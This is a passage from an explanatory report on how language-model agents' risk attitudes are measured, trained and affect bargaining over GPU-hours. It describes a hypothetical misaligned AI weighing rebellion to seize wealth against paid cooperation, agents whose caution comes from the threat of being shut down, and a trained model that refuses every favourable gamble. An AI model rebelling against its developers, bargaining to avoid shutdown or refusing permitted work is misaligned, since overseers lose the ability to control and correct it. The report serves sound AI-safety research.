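The sure amounts should lie on both sides of the gamble's average of 30 hours because agents make mistakes. If every sure amount were below 30 hours, a risk-neutral agent should always gamble, and any mistake would look like risk aversion. The gambles should also include the outcome of failed talks, since the agent's attitude to risks between that outcome and a normal share affects the split most. The agent shouldn't know that its answers will affect its share, or it may misstate its attitude.

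### Choosing a curve and testing it

One switching point isn't enough to determine which curve is right. A CARA agent with an α of about 0.02 per dollar also switches at 15 hours, and so does the agent described earlier that values hours linearly but squares the probability of winning. Their choices in other gambles distinguish them.

| Even-chance gamble, in hours | CRRA, γ = 0.5 | CARA, α ≈ 0.02 per dollar | Squares the probability |
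|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 120 or 0 | 30 | 16.9 | 30 |
| 60 or 20 | 37.3 | 32.6 | 30 |

Doubling the stakes identifies the CARA agent, and raising the worse outcome distinguishes the other two from each other. Changing only the odds of the first gamble would not distinguish them, because both value a chance p of 60 hours at 60p² hours.

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe human choices, takes more data to fit. In this theory, an agent judges outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, gives losses extra weight and may distort probabilities. The data must therefore include gambles with several odds, including some in which the agent could lose hours it already holds.

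Noise creates a less obvious problem under the usual choice rule with λ, which Battaglini and Palfrey used. Suppose an agent chooses between a sure 20 hours and an even chance of 60 or 5. With λ = 10, an agent with γ = 1 (for which utility is ln x) takes the sure 20 hours about 81% of the time. An agent with γ = 1.4 takes them equally often, but one with γ = 3 takes them only 52% of the time, because the CRRA formula shrinks all the utility differences as γ rises. A very cautious agent can therefore seem to be choosing almost at random. A choice rule based on the gap in certainty equivalents avoids this problem, because the three agents' certainty equivalents for the gamble are 17.3, 12.9 and 7.0 hours, so the gap from the sure 20 hours widens as γ rises.

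In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) warn that researchers often interpret a fitted utility curve without checking whether it predicts choices. They gave six small language models randomly generated pairs of lotteries, fitted CRRA, CARA, prospect theory and several other families of utility curves to the choices, and tested the best one for each language model on new pairs.

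| Model | Training | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base (trained only to predict text) | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Tuned to follow instructions | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Tuned to follow instructions | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | Tuned for mathematics | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Tuned for reasoning | 60% |

Guessing would get 50% right, so a γ for the last model would mean very little. Wang and colleagues conclude that utility curves describe instruction-tuned models fairly well, but base models and models aligned using human feedback less well. But they tested only one or two models of each kind, and the models in the last two rows also had specialized training, so the evidence about alignment is weak. The best-fitting curves were often not concave.

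These differences did not show up on a standard 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, where all six models scored as average when the prompt didn't ask for boldness or caution.

### Inferring curvature from behavior

When the only evidence is a record of an agent's actions, inverse reinforcement learning can infer goals that would explain them. Its risk-sensitive version also estimates how the agent treats uncertainty. Like Battaglini and Palfrey's estimation, it looks for the goals and attitude to uncertainty that make the recorded actions most probable.

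Bargaining moves can also be used this way. If an agent settles for 20 of 60 hours against a risk-neutral opponent, and both have a fallback of zero, the Nash solution implies γ = 0.5. But this estimate attributes the agent's smaller share entirely to the curvature of its utility function, and at least four other things could have lowered it.

An agent's beliefs are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Suppose an agent accepts 20 hours when it could have held out for 40 with a 60% chance of success. If it knew the odds, its γ must be at least 0.26. But a risk-neutral agent that put the chance at 45% would also have accepted.

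Impatience can produce the same 20/40 split, as we saw with alternating offers. A preference for equality can also look like caution. Suppose an agent values hours linearly but loses 0.6 of an hour's worth of utility for each hour it is ahead of the other party. For every hour it takes above 30, it gains one hour's worth of utility but loses 1.2 because it is two hours further ahead, so it never asks for more than 30. An agent that makes random errors will also accept some poor offers, and if we don't allow for errors when estimating its risk attitude, we will mistake these for signs of caution.

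*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) measured some of these traits separately in models of the GPT-4 generation. In games where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, the models generally showed more guilt about being ahead than people do, and less envy about being behind. They also discounted future money more steeply than people. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed a basic test of consistency in choosing between gambles, and both were less risk-averse over gains than people. If γ is estimated from how models like these bargain, it could therefore be too high even if their choices between gambles are nearly risk-neutral.

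A menu avoids most of these problems because it gives the odds, delivers every outcome at the same time and varies only the agent's own amount. Bargaining records are still useful for checking whether the γ estimated from a menu predicts how the agent bargains.

### What language models choose

In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 models five tasks, repeating each 100 times. In one task, the model had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount. Each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, so a risk-neutral agent should bet all $10. If the agent ignores any wealth beyond the $10, it should bet $6.67 with γ = 0.1, $1.29 with γ = 0.5, and 62 cents with γ = 1. The task therefore separates slightly cautious agents well, but it separates very cautious ones badly because their bets are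 all small.

Some models always bet everything and others bet little or nothing. The bet is favorable and a small enough stake carries almost no risk, so the curvature of a model's utility function can't by itself explain betting nothing, unless the best stake rounds to zero. A model that bets nothing may be following a rule against gambling.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether alignment training causes caution. They further trained GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behavior. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its risk appetite by 2% to 8%, and the caution persisted when the researchers prompted the model to take more risks. Some of the aligned models refused to invest at all, which suggests that at least part of the effect is reluctance to gamble. That reluctance wouldn't necessarily make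 a model accept a smaller share in a negotiation.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios and answer with a single letter, which left no room for reasoning. Each portfolio had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent. They fitted the utility function

μ − β(σ² + μ²),

in which a higher β means more risk aversion. For the seven models with public weights, they read the strength of each preference directly from the scores that the model computes for each possible answer. For the other five, they estimated it from repeated choices.

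All twelve models were risk-averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. An agent should choose the second if its β is below about 0.0056, so the fitted curves imply that Qwen would choose it and Ministral wouldn't. However, at Ministral's β, the formula makes utility fall once returns exceed 44%. No sensible investor would prefer a lower return, so the estimate shouldn't be applied far beyond the portfolios in the test.

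To check their method, Buchanan and Foster trained one copy of a model toward a β of 0.0001 and another toward 0.0045, then measured 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both estimates are close to the targets, although each misses by more than three standard errors.

The most recent models look different in simpler gambles. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a Rethink Priorities study, offered models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or none and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. The tokens had no outside value. A risk-neutral model that takes the sure 10 when the options tie would switch from the gamble to the sure amount at about 9.5. The switching point of OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.6 with GPT-4.1 to 9.3 with GPT-5.1 and 9.5 with GPT-5.6. An agent with γ = 0.5, like the students in the committee experiment, would switch at 5.

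Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models simply calculate expected values and choose the option with the higher one. Consistent with this, the older models were closer to risk-neutral when the prompt asked them to reason first or showed all the sure amounts together. This could also help explain why Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion everywhere, since their models had to answer without reasoning. The investment setting probably matters too. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash became strongly risk-averse when Mikaelson and colleagues asked them to choose a fund for teachers' pensions, although they were nearly risk-neutral in most other realistic scenarios.

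Not all the evidence points toward risk neutrality. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports a wide set of experiments on human biases, in which larger and more advanced models responded more like humans in tasks that depend on preferences. A designer should therefore measure the risk attitude of the particular model being used, and do so again after an update.

### Whether the answers hold when the question changes

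Irrelevant changes to a prompt hardly affect some recent models. Mikaelson and colleagues tested 37 rephrasings of the 20-token gamble and 31 versions with irrelevant or uninformative sentences added. They also changed the order of the options and the format of the answer. The switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 moved by less than 0.2 tokens. Claude Opus 5's switching point moved more, by 0.4 to 1.5 tokens depending on what changed.

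The models in Buchanan and Foster's study were much more sensitive to presentation. When both portfolios were identical, GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet nearly always chose the same letter. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both also changed the relative odds of choosing each of the first two. The models still ranked portfolios consistently and preferred those with higher returns and lower risk. An experimenter can remove the bias toward one position by asking every question in both orders and averaging the answers, as Buchanan and Foster did.

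Larger changes had more effect. The table shows two of Mikaelson and colleagues' experiments. In the first, the model chose for different beneficiaries. In the second, it faced dollar gambles that paid either half or one and a half times the average, with equal probability.

| Model | Switching point for itself, in tokens | For a human | For another AI | Share of the average given up to avoid risk, $10 gamble | Same, $10 million gamble |
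|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 5% | 15% |

It matters whom the agent is choosing for, because an agent normally bargains for a principal. Under CRRA utility, Opus 5 has a γ of about 0.12 when choosing for itself and 0.25 when choosing for a person. If it bargained with a risk-neutral agent and both got nothing without a deal, it would get about 28 of the 60 hours with the first value and 26 with the second. The model's extra caution when choosing for a person would therefore lose that person about two hours.

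Across different stakes, the four models' results fall between the predictions of CRRA and CARA, but much closer to CRRA. A CRRA agent would give up the same percentage at every scale, whereas a CARA agent that gave up 5% of a $10 gamble would give up about 50% at $10 million, since it would value the gamble at barely more than the worse outcome. Ouyang and colleagues found stable attitudes when they raised the stakes from $10 to $1,000. This doesn't conflict with the newer result, because an increase of 10 percentage points over a millionfold range amounts to only about 3 points over a hundredfold range, which is easy to miss.

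A model's risk attitude also depends on the good at stake. Sonnet 5 was risk-neutral with tokens but not with dollars. When told in a prompt that more tokens meant more GPU cores for themselves, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 became more cautious, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't change. The models may not have believed they would get any cores.

Some goods aren't things an agent wants to maximize. In one scenario, Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 of every 100 decisions made without human review over an even chance of 80 or 10. It explained that it didn't value independence for its own sake and that human oversight could catch its errors. The choice would look extremely risk-averse if Opus 5 always preferred more independence, but its explanation suggests that it doesn't. A model might not always prefer more compute for itself either, so a test should first check whether it prefers a guaranteed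 40 hours of compute to a guaranteed 20.

A model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent, as Mikaelson and colleagues themselves say. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet set the minimum price in 60 rounds of auctions. The models' average minimums were between 16 and 23, compared with 27 for people, and their choices varied less than people's. Given how the experiment generated bids, a risk-neutral seller should have asked for at least 42. A low minimum makes a sale more likely, so the models' choices are consistent with risk aversion, but the models may instead have failed to work out the best price.

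### When the agent needs the resource to keep going

An agent with a linear utility function can look risk-averse or risk-seeking if running out of a resource would stop it. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) illustrates this with a game. A player starts with $1 and chooses between two coins in each round. One always pays $1, and the other wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The player is out when it has no money left, but it can't lose more than it has.

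With three rounds to play, the risky coin is the better first choice even though its average payoff is zero. If the player loses, it loses only its $1 and the chance to continue, while winning gives it $11. Assuming the best play afterwards, the average final balance is $6.875 after starting with the risky coin and $6.50 after starting with the safe one. With ten rounds, the safe coin is better because going broke early means missing more rounds. A player with plenty of money picks the coin with the higher average payoff. Low funds can therefore lead a player to gamble when few rounds remain but play safe when there are many left.

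Jarne Ornia and colleagues tried the game on a few language models. With ten rounds, all of them chose the safe coin. With three rounds, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the risky coin when told to reason as much as they needed, and the safe coin when told to reason little. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason at length before answering, also chose the safe coin. The demonstration was small, but it shows that the amount of reasoning can change an agent's apparent risk attitude even when it is instructed to maximize the average return.

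The same problem arises when an agent bargains for the compute it runs on. Suppose an agent values hours linearly, needs at least 10 this period to keep running, and expects 30 more in later periods if it keeps running. An even chance of 60 hours or none is worth 30 hours now plus half of the later 30, or 45. A sure 15 hours plus the later 30 is also worth 45. The agent therefore switches from the gamble to the sure amount at 15 hours, and a standard fit gives γ = 0.5 even though its utility is linear. If it needed 40 hours to keep running, it would take the gamble over a sure 35 and look risk-seeking.

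The cause also affects the split. In the Nash split against a risk-neutral opponent, an agent with γ = 0.5 would get 20 hours. The agent that needs 10 hours to keep running gets only 15, because it would also lose the later 30 hours if the talks failed. If the operator guarantees that this agent will keep running even if the talks fail, its share rises to 30 hours.

An experimenter can separate the two causes by giving the agent the menu twice, once under its normal conditions and once with a credible guarantee that it will keep running. If the switching point moves from 15 hours to 30, the agent's caution came from the threat of being stopped, and the operator can remove that caution without retraining the agent. If the switching point stays at 15, the caution probably comes from how the agent values hours or from a dislike of risk itself.

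## Training an AI agent to have a chosen risk attitude

A developer who finds an agent too bold or too timid can try to change its risk attitude. The most detailed argument for doing so is Forethought's proposal, which the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill published in June 2026. They want developers to train AI systems to follow a CARA curve over money and compute, so that a system prefers modest, reliable payment to a small chance of something much bigger. They designed the proposal for deals between humans and AI systems, not for agents that bargain with each other, but an agent with this training may well be just as cautious when it negotiates over GPU-hours.

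### Modest pay instead of a long shot

The proposal is a safeguard against AI systems whose goals turn out to differ from what their developers intended. Suppose such a system could rebel, with a 50% chance of seizing enormous wealth and otherwise ending up with nothing. If it cooperates, its developers promise it x dollars, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay. A risk-neutral system would cooperate only for 98% of what it could seize. For a system with α = 0.01 per dollar, no amount of wealth has a utility above 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. The system cooperates if

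0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

and $394 is enough. Thornley and MacAskill put this at about 10 cents a day if the system discounts future payments by 10% a year. With an α 10,000 times smaller, the offer would have to be $3.94 million, which they think could still be worth paying for a very capable system.

Making a system more risk-averse doesn't always make it safer. If α is above about 0.07 per dollar, the same system would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

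### Why CARA

A CRRA agent with γ below 1 has no upper limit on its utility, so a large enough prize can always tempt it to gamble. A CARA agent's utility does have an upper limit, and the agent doesn't become more willing to take risks as it gets richer, which matters if developers are going to pay it for years.

CARA is also easier to train accurately. Adding the same independent gamble to every option doesn't change a CARA agent's choice, and no other kind of risk-averse agent has this property. A trainer can therefore tell which choice to reward without knowing how much the agent already has, what it expects to earn, or whether it counts money paid to its copies as its own.

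Thornley and MacAskill also think a CARA agent is less likely to reason its way out of its caution. Other risk-averse agents may notice that risks average out over many independent gambles, and start accepting gambles they would refuse individually. A CARA agent that refuses one such gamble will refuse any number of them.

This matters when agents divide a pool repeatedly. Over 60 periods, taking turns with the whole pool hardly hurts the student described earlier, who has γ = 0.5 over total earnings. For an agent with α = 0.01 per dollar, taking turns is 34% worse than a steady equal share, however many periods there are.

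In bargaining, though, CARA's independence from wealth is a drawback. A CARA agent's share of a large pool stays small however wealthy the agent is, whereas a CRRA agent's share rises with the hours it holds elsewhere.

### Objections to the proposal

Thornley and MacAskill accept that the training encourages a system to want resources, and that a system without this desire might be safer. But they doubt that developers could build such a system, because money and compute help with almost any goal, so they would rather shape the desire than try to remove it.

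Outsiders might also hire a system that works for so little. Proponents reply that a very cautious system gives more weight to an offer's reliability than to its size. If it estimates a 51% chance that its developers will pay and at most a 50% chance that a stranger will, no sum the stranger offers can persuade it.

The worry about refusals is harder to answer. An agent with α = 0.01 per dollar would turn down a nearly certain gift of any number of GPU-hours to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing 1,000 hours. It might also refuse worthwhile instructions because of unlikely dangers. Thornley and MacAskill reply that a paid system could spend its money on softening a disaster, so it would have less need to avoid every risk of one. They admit that this doesn't fully solve the problem, and advise against combining CARA with a goal such as maximizing human welfare without limits.

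Training a model to have one trait can also give it others. A model that learns to avoid risk might become generally timid, or regretful when bets fail. They recommend experiments to test whether this happens.

In practice, developers can train a system only on small gambles, but the choice they worry about involves enormous stakes. The caution it learns from the small gambles has to carry over to that choice, and researchers have started to test whether it does.

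### Prompts, worked answers and steering

The simplest way to change a model's choices is to give it a prompt that describes the risk attitude. This works immediately but leaves the model unchanged, so the effect can disappear when the prompt is removed. Wang and colleagues found that further training gave more stable control than prompting.

One way to train a risk attitude is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer gives the model questions with worked answers and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make similar answers more likely. Preference optimization uses two answers to each question and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. To teach CARA, the developer can use better answers based on the CARA utility curve and worse answers based on a straight line.

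Training on ties means fine-tuning an agent on questions, some of which have two or three equally good options. For an agent with α = 0.01 per dollar, a guaranteed 21.5 GPU-hours is as good as a 50% chance of 60 GPU-hours and a 50% chance of none. A tie shows the exact point where the agent's preference should switch, whereas an ordinary question shows only which side of that point the options are on.

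Activation steering changes a model's behavior without changing its weights. A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for a direction in these numbers that separates cautious answers from bold ones, then add some multiple of it to the activations whenever the model runs. Adding more should make the model more cautious, but a given amount doesn't correspond to any particular α.

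Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) present another adjustable method in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They train one model at many risk levels and add a small network that adjusts some of the model's weights to suit the level the user picks. They found this more reliable than stating the level in the prompt. They wanted to prevent rare harmful answers, so at a level of 0.1, training is based only on the worst 10% of the model's answers.

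Applying that measure to GPU-hours would make an agent dislike risk itself without valuing each extra hour less than the last, as in Yaari's dual theory. At a level of two thirds, for example, the agent would be indifferent between a guaranteed 15 hours and an even chance of 60 hours or none.

### Real lotteries and payment tied to reward

A capable system may notice that the gambles in its training are imaginary. Thornley and MacAskill therefore suggest offering real ones, such as a choice between $4 for sure and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The trainer rewards the choice that fits the target curve, runs the lottery, and lets the system spend its winnings, subject to safety checks. This method takes time away from other training and works only where the trainer knows what probabilities the system assigns to the outcomes.

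Their other method attaches payments to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The trainer sets each payment so that the utility it adds is proportional to the reward. Leaving out discounting, a system that already has A dollars receives the following payment for a reward r:

P = (1/α) × ln(1 / (1 − βr·e^(αA))).

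Here β sets the overall scale. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, a system that starts with nothing gets $10.54 for its first reward of 1, $11.78 for the second and $69.31 for the ninth. The payments grow because each extra dollar adds less utility. No payment is large enough for the tenth, so the trainer has to cap the total.

Under this rule, the behavior with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected utility of money. The system can therefore learn the risk attitude while it learns its tasks, and the trainer doesn't need to know any odds. But if a task can only be passed or failed, bold and cautious systems both try to pass, so the payments can't train a risk attitude. For such tasks, Thornley and MacAskill suggest letting the system bet on its own success. They report no experiments with either method.

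### Small gambles in training, huge ones in the test

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tried more conventional methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained it on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Each test question included the best option for an agent with α = 0.01 per dollar and a riskier option with a higher average payoff.

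Before training, the model picked the safer option about 2% of the time. The rate rose to about 70% with either worked answers or ties, to 52% with preference optimization, and to 39% with activation steering. Caution can carry over from small stakes to extremely large ones, but even the best versions chose the long-odds gamble nearly a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method isn't yet consistent enough to serve as a safeguard.

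A conference abstract of the same paper gives slightly different figures and reports that the caution partly carried over to GPU-hours. It also describes steering as unreliable, with poor results on Qwen and Gemma models and better results on Llama.

### Writing caution into a model's character

Character training describes the kind of agent the model should be and leaves the model to infer what that implies. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote twelve versions of a constitution, each a list of 8 to 13 first-person statements. One statement begins "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". Every version sets α at 0.01 per dollar unless the developer chooses another value.

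1. The model responds to everyday decisions, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one, without seeing the constitution.
2. A frozen copy of the model, with the constitution in its prompt, calculates how likely it would have been to write each word of the response.
3. Training makes words more likely if the frozen copy favors them more than the model does, and less likely if it favors them less.
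4. The process repeats for 500 rounds.

The training prompts contained no menus of gambles. Dhoot and colleagues compared the results with those of three methods from the earlier study, which do train on such menus. The table shows how often each model chose the option that α = 0.01 implies, averaged over three sets of money gambles.

| Model | Untrained | Worked answers | Ties | Preference pairs | Character training, average | Character training, best version | Constitution in the prompt |
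|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 69% | 52% | 47% | 49% | 54% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 19% | 16% | 43% | 32% | 39% | 86% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 66% | 59% | 11% | 77% | 86% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 47% | 89% | 13% | 69% | 91% | 88% |

No method worked well on all four models. Character training beat or nearly matched the prompt on the Gemma models but had much less effect on the Qwen models, although all four followed the constitution easily when it was in their context. The best version of character training was the best of twelve attempts, while the other training methods had one attempt each.

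Statements of identity worked better than procedures such as "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control, I start by...". Adding worked examples to the constitution usually made the results worse. The amount of training mattered more than most details of the wording, and the Gemma models barely changed over their first two million tokens of training.

Later training could undo some of this work, or add to it as alignment training did in the experiments by Ouyang and colleagues.

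### When there is no menu to choose from

An agent that bargains rarely gets a list of gambles with their odds, so Dhoot and colleagues ran tests in other formats. In one, the model said how much of a budget it would put into a gamble. Another offered gambles that an agent with α = 0.01 should accept but one with α = 0.1 should reject. The table gives the results for the best character-trained version of each model, with the untrained model's results in parentheses.

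| Model | GPU-hours, with a menu | Budget close to the α = 0.01 optimum | Favorable gambles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54% (37%) | 75% (9%) | 97% (100%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% (29%) | 86% (11%) | 98% (100%) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 75% (19%) | 56% (19%) | 59% (100%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 81% (23%) | 0% (8%) | 0% (100%) |

The Gemma-4-31B version had the highest score on the money menus, yet here it put nothing into any gamble and refused every favorable one, usually without calculating. The menus could easily miss this problem. One question offered an 86% chance of $28,000 or a 78% chance of $890,000, with a loss of $70,000 otherwise. At such stakes, an agent with α = 0.01 picks the option with the smaller chance of a loss. A model can do the same without having learned anything about how much risk is worth taking.

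Models trained on worked answers sometimes failed in the opposite direction. Both Qwen models gave very short answers in the budget test and nearly always put everything into the gamble.

The character-trained Qwen models did far better on the budget test than on the menus, perhaps partly because the menu test told them to think briefly, while in the budget test they wrote out long calculations, as the constitution asks. An agent's caution in a negotiation could therefore depend on how much it reasons before replying. If it refuses all risk when it answers quickly, as the Gemma-4-31B version did, it might accept any guaranteed share, however small.

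An agent's caution may also depend on whose resources it thinks it is risking. Under the constitution, the model should be cautious only with its own resources and follow a user's preferences when it acts for a user. With a user's money, the character-trained Gemma-4-31B made the cautious choice 26% of the time, close to the untrained model's 21%. The version trained on ties did so 81% of the time. An agent bargaining for its principal might therefore show little of its trained caution if it was character-trained, but impose that caution on the principal if it was trained on ties.

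### From α to γ

The committee predictions use γ, while these training methods aim for an α. Pratt's measure of curvature is α for a CARA agent and γ/x for a CRRA agent that holds x. The two curves therefore bend equally at x dollars if

γ = αx.

At α = 0.01 per dollar and $2 per GPU-hour, this gives the following values.

| Holding | Value | Equivalent γ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 GPU-hours | $40 | 0.4 |
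| 60 GPU-hours | $120 | 1.2 |
| 200 GPU-hours | $400 | 4 |
| 2,000 GPU-hours | $4,000 | 40 |

With an equal share of a 60-hour pool, the agent is slightly less cautious than Battaglini and Palfrey's students, whose γ they estimated at 0.5. If the pool is 6,000 hours, the agent is far more cautious than their extreme case of 0.95. A designer who wants a γ of 0.5 at an equal share needs an α of 0.0125 per dollar for the small pool and 0.000125 for the large one.

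The unit matters too. The test with GPU-hours apparently applied 0.01 per hour instead of per dollar, which at $2 an hour is half as much risk aversion.

The conversion works only for small gambles around the given holding. If an agent might end up with nothing, CRRA makes it more cautious than the matching CARA curve does. A CARA agent with α = 0.0125 values an even chance of 60 hours or none at 19.7 hours, while a CRRA agent with γ = 0.5 values it at 15. For rotating divisions, calculating the steady equivalent directly is safer. The next table lists these equivalents for α = 0.01 per dollar.

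| Arrangement for three members | 60-hour pool | 6,000-hour pool |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division in every period | 20 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Two members share, at random | 17.9 hours | 54.9 hours |
| One member takes all, at random | 13.3 hours | 20.3 hours |

With the large pool, the agent would give up nearly everything to avoid a period with nothing, but it might not defend an equal division. A steady 200 hours already gives it 98% of its maximum possible utility, so a less risk-averse member could win its vote with a small but reliable share and keep most of the pool. Training every agent to this α might make one-winner rotation less likely without making the shares equal.

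### A stronger preference for early reward

As a side effect, character training made all four models more likely to take an early reward than wait for a better one in a standard set of questions about such choices. Averaged over the twelve constitutions, the share of early choices rose from 55% to 68% in Qwen3.5-9B, from 33% to 72% in Qwen3.8-27B, from 25% to 43% in Gemma-4-12B and from 7% to 26% in Gemma-4-31B.

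If training also makes an agent less patient, it could work against equal division, because a proposer who shares gives up hours now for steadier shares later. Suppose an agent with α = 0.01 per dollar can either take all 60 hours, after which the whole pool keeps rotating, or propose an equal division that will last. If it adds up utility period by period, as in the committee model, it prefers the equal division only when δ is above 0.79. A committee with δ = 0.83 just meets this condition. If training made the agent value each following period 10% less, its effective δ would drop from 0.83 to about 0.75, and it would take all 60 hours. It would also get fewer hours in alternating offers with a more patient opponent.

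The content of the constitution seems to cause at least part of the effect. When Dhoot and colleagues trained the Gemma models on risk-neutral or risk-seeking constitutions, the models chose the early reward less often than before training. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, even a constitution about running a small mineral museum raised the rate of choosing the early reward from 33% to 53%, so some of the increase in that model came from the training process itself. Among the models that gave enough readable answers, training on worked answers, ties or preference pairs raised the rate by at most five percentage points.

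The models may also have chosen the early reward because it seemed safer, not because they were impatient. A designer could test this by offering the agent 20 GPU-hours now or 25 in the next period, with delivery guaranteed in both cases. If the agent switches to the 25 once delivery is certain, a reliable schedule may be enough to protect an equal division.

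## Testing whether AI agents bargain as people do

A developer can make an agent more cautious, but the agent's share of a pool may not change as theory predicts. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies the risk attitudes of language-model agents and measures how they split a resource. The closest studies instead vary the voting rule, the stakes, the opponent or the model. Their results suggest that agents may share, or fail to share, for reasons unrelated to risk.

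### Majority and unanimity with one model in every role

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had GPT-4.1 play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative chose a final offer from a menu of eight plans, and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, every group received a fallback payoff. In 12 games the groups' interests conflicted, and only one plan on the menu left everyone better off. Ali ran each of these games twice under each voting rule, with and without the messages that had accompanied earlier offers.

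Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, each at one group's expense. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both helped every group. The majority result matches what theory predicts for selfish members and resembles the two-member coalitions that form in impatient human committees. Unanimity raised the lowest payoff by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, mainly by stopping bad deals. Although every group would have gained from the compromise, the proposers put it to a vote only twice, and the other representatives never suggested it.

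Ali then studied these missed compromises using Qwen3-Next-80B, with a menu of four plans and a unanimity rule. Before the proposer made an offer, the representative that stood to lose from the proposer's favorite plan could make a public request. In one game, the fallback gave the proposer's group 41 points and the other two groups 42 each. The second group's representative asked for a plan that gave the three groups 51, 58 and 60 points, but the proposer offered one that gave them 77, 33 and 71. The second representative vetoed it, so everyone got the fallback. Another plan, which gave 57, 47 and 50, would have been better for the proposer than the requested plan and better for every group than the fallback.

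Two copies of the proposer played each of 60 games. Both were reminded that the offer needed three yes votes, but only one was shown how many groups would gain under each plan. The copy without this count reached agreements that helped everyone in 6 games, and the copy with it did so in 31. The voters, who never saw the count, approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the representative facing a loss vetoed each of the other 83. Two of the four plans helped everyone, so picking a plan at random would have succeeded about as often as the proposer did with the count.

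A willingness to take risks doesn't explain these failures. In the game above, a risk-neutral proposer should prefer the 77-point plan to the 57-point plan only if it believes the 77-point plan has more than a 44% chance of approval. With γ = 0.5 over the points, the threshold is 48%, so curvature hardly affects the decision. The actual chance was close to zero. The proposer apparently misjudged or ignored how the others would vote, and an agent that does this may fail to reach the predicted split whatever its γ.

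Ali used the same model in every role, so only the rule or the display differed between conditions, and Ali can attribute the change in outcomes to that difference. But this design can't show how different models would treat each other, or whether a cautious agent would lose to a bold one. Each game also ended after one binding vote, so the members had no future shares to protect. Both models were more than a year old when Ali published the results in November 2026.

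### Similar gains, different conduct

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu et al., 2026) compared people with AI agents in a trading game. Groups of three traded colored chips that the players valued differently. One player might value a blue chip at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, so both could gain from a trade. Each player made three offers, and a trade went through if at least one of the others accepted. The researchers recruited 216 people, then gave the same starting chips and values to language models and to Bayesian agents, which were programmed to estimate the other players' values and update those estimates after every response.

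In the three-color version of the game, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible gain and language models up to 62%, but they bargained differently. People made offers that looked fairer but were rejected more often, while the language models conceded more and usually reached a deal. The Bayesian agents achieved the most, 74% to 80% across the game's three versions, by making self-interested offers, though the others often rejected them.

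A risk-averse agent would offer a lot to avoid rejection, but Qian and colleagues didn't measure risk attitudes. The game also doesn't test majority voting, because two players can't take chips from the third. The language models were May 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers also tried two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but these couldn't reliably propose valid trades.

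The ultimatum game is a simpler test, in which one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other refuses. Araujo and Uhlig (2026) ran it on six models in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a University of Chicago working paper. Human proposers offer slightly more than 40% on average, and most often half.

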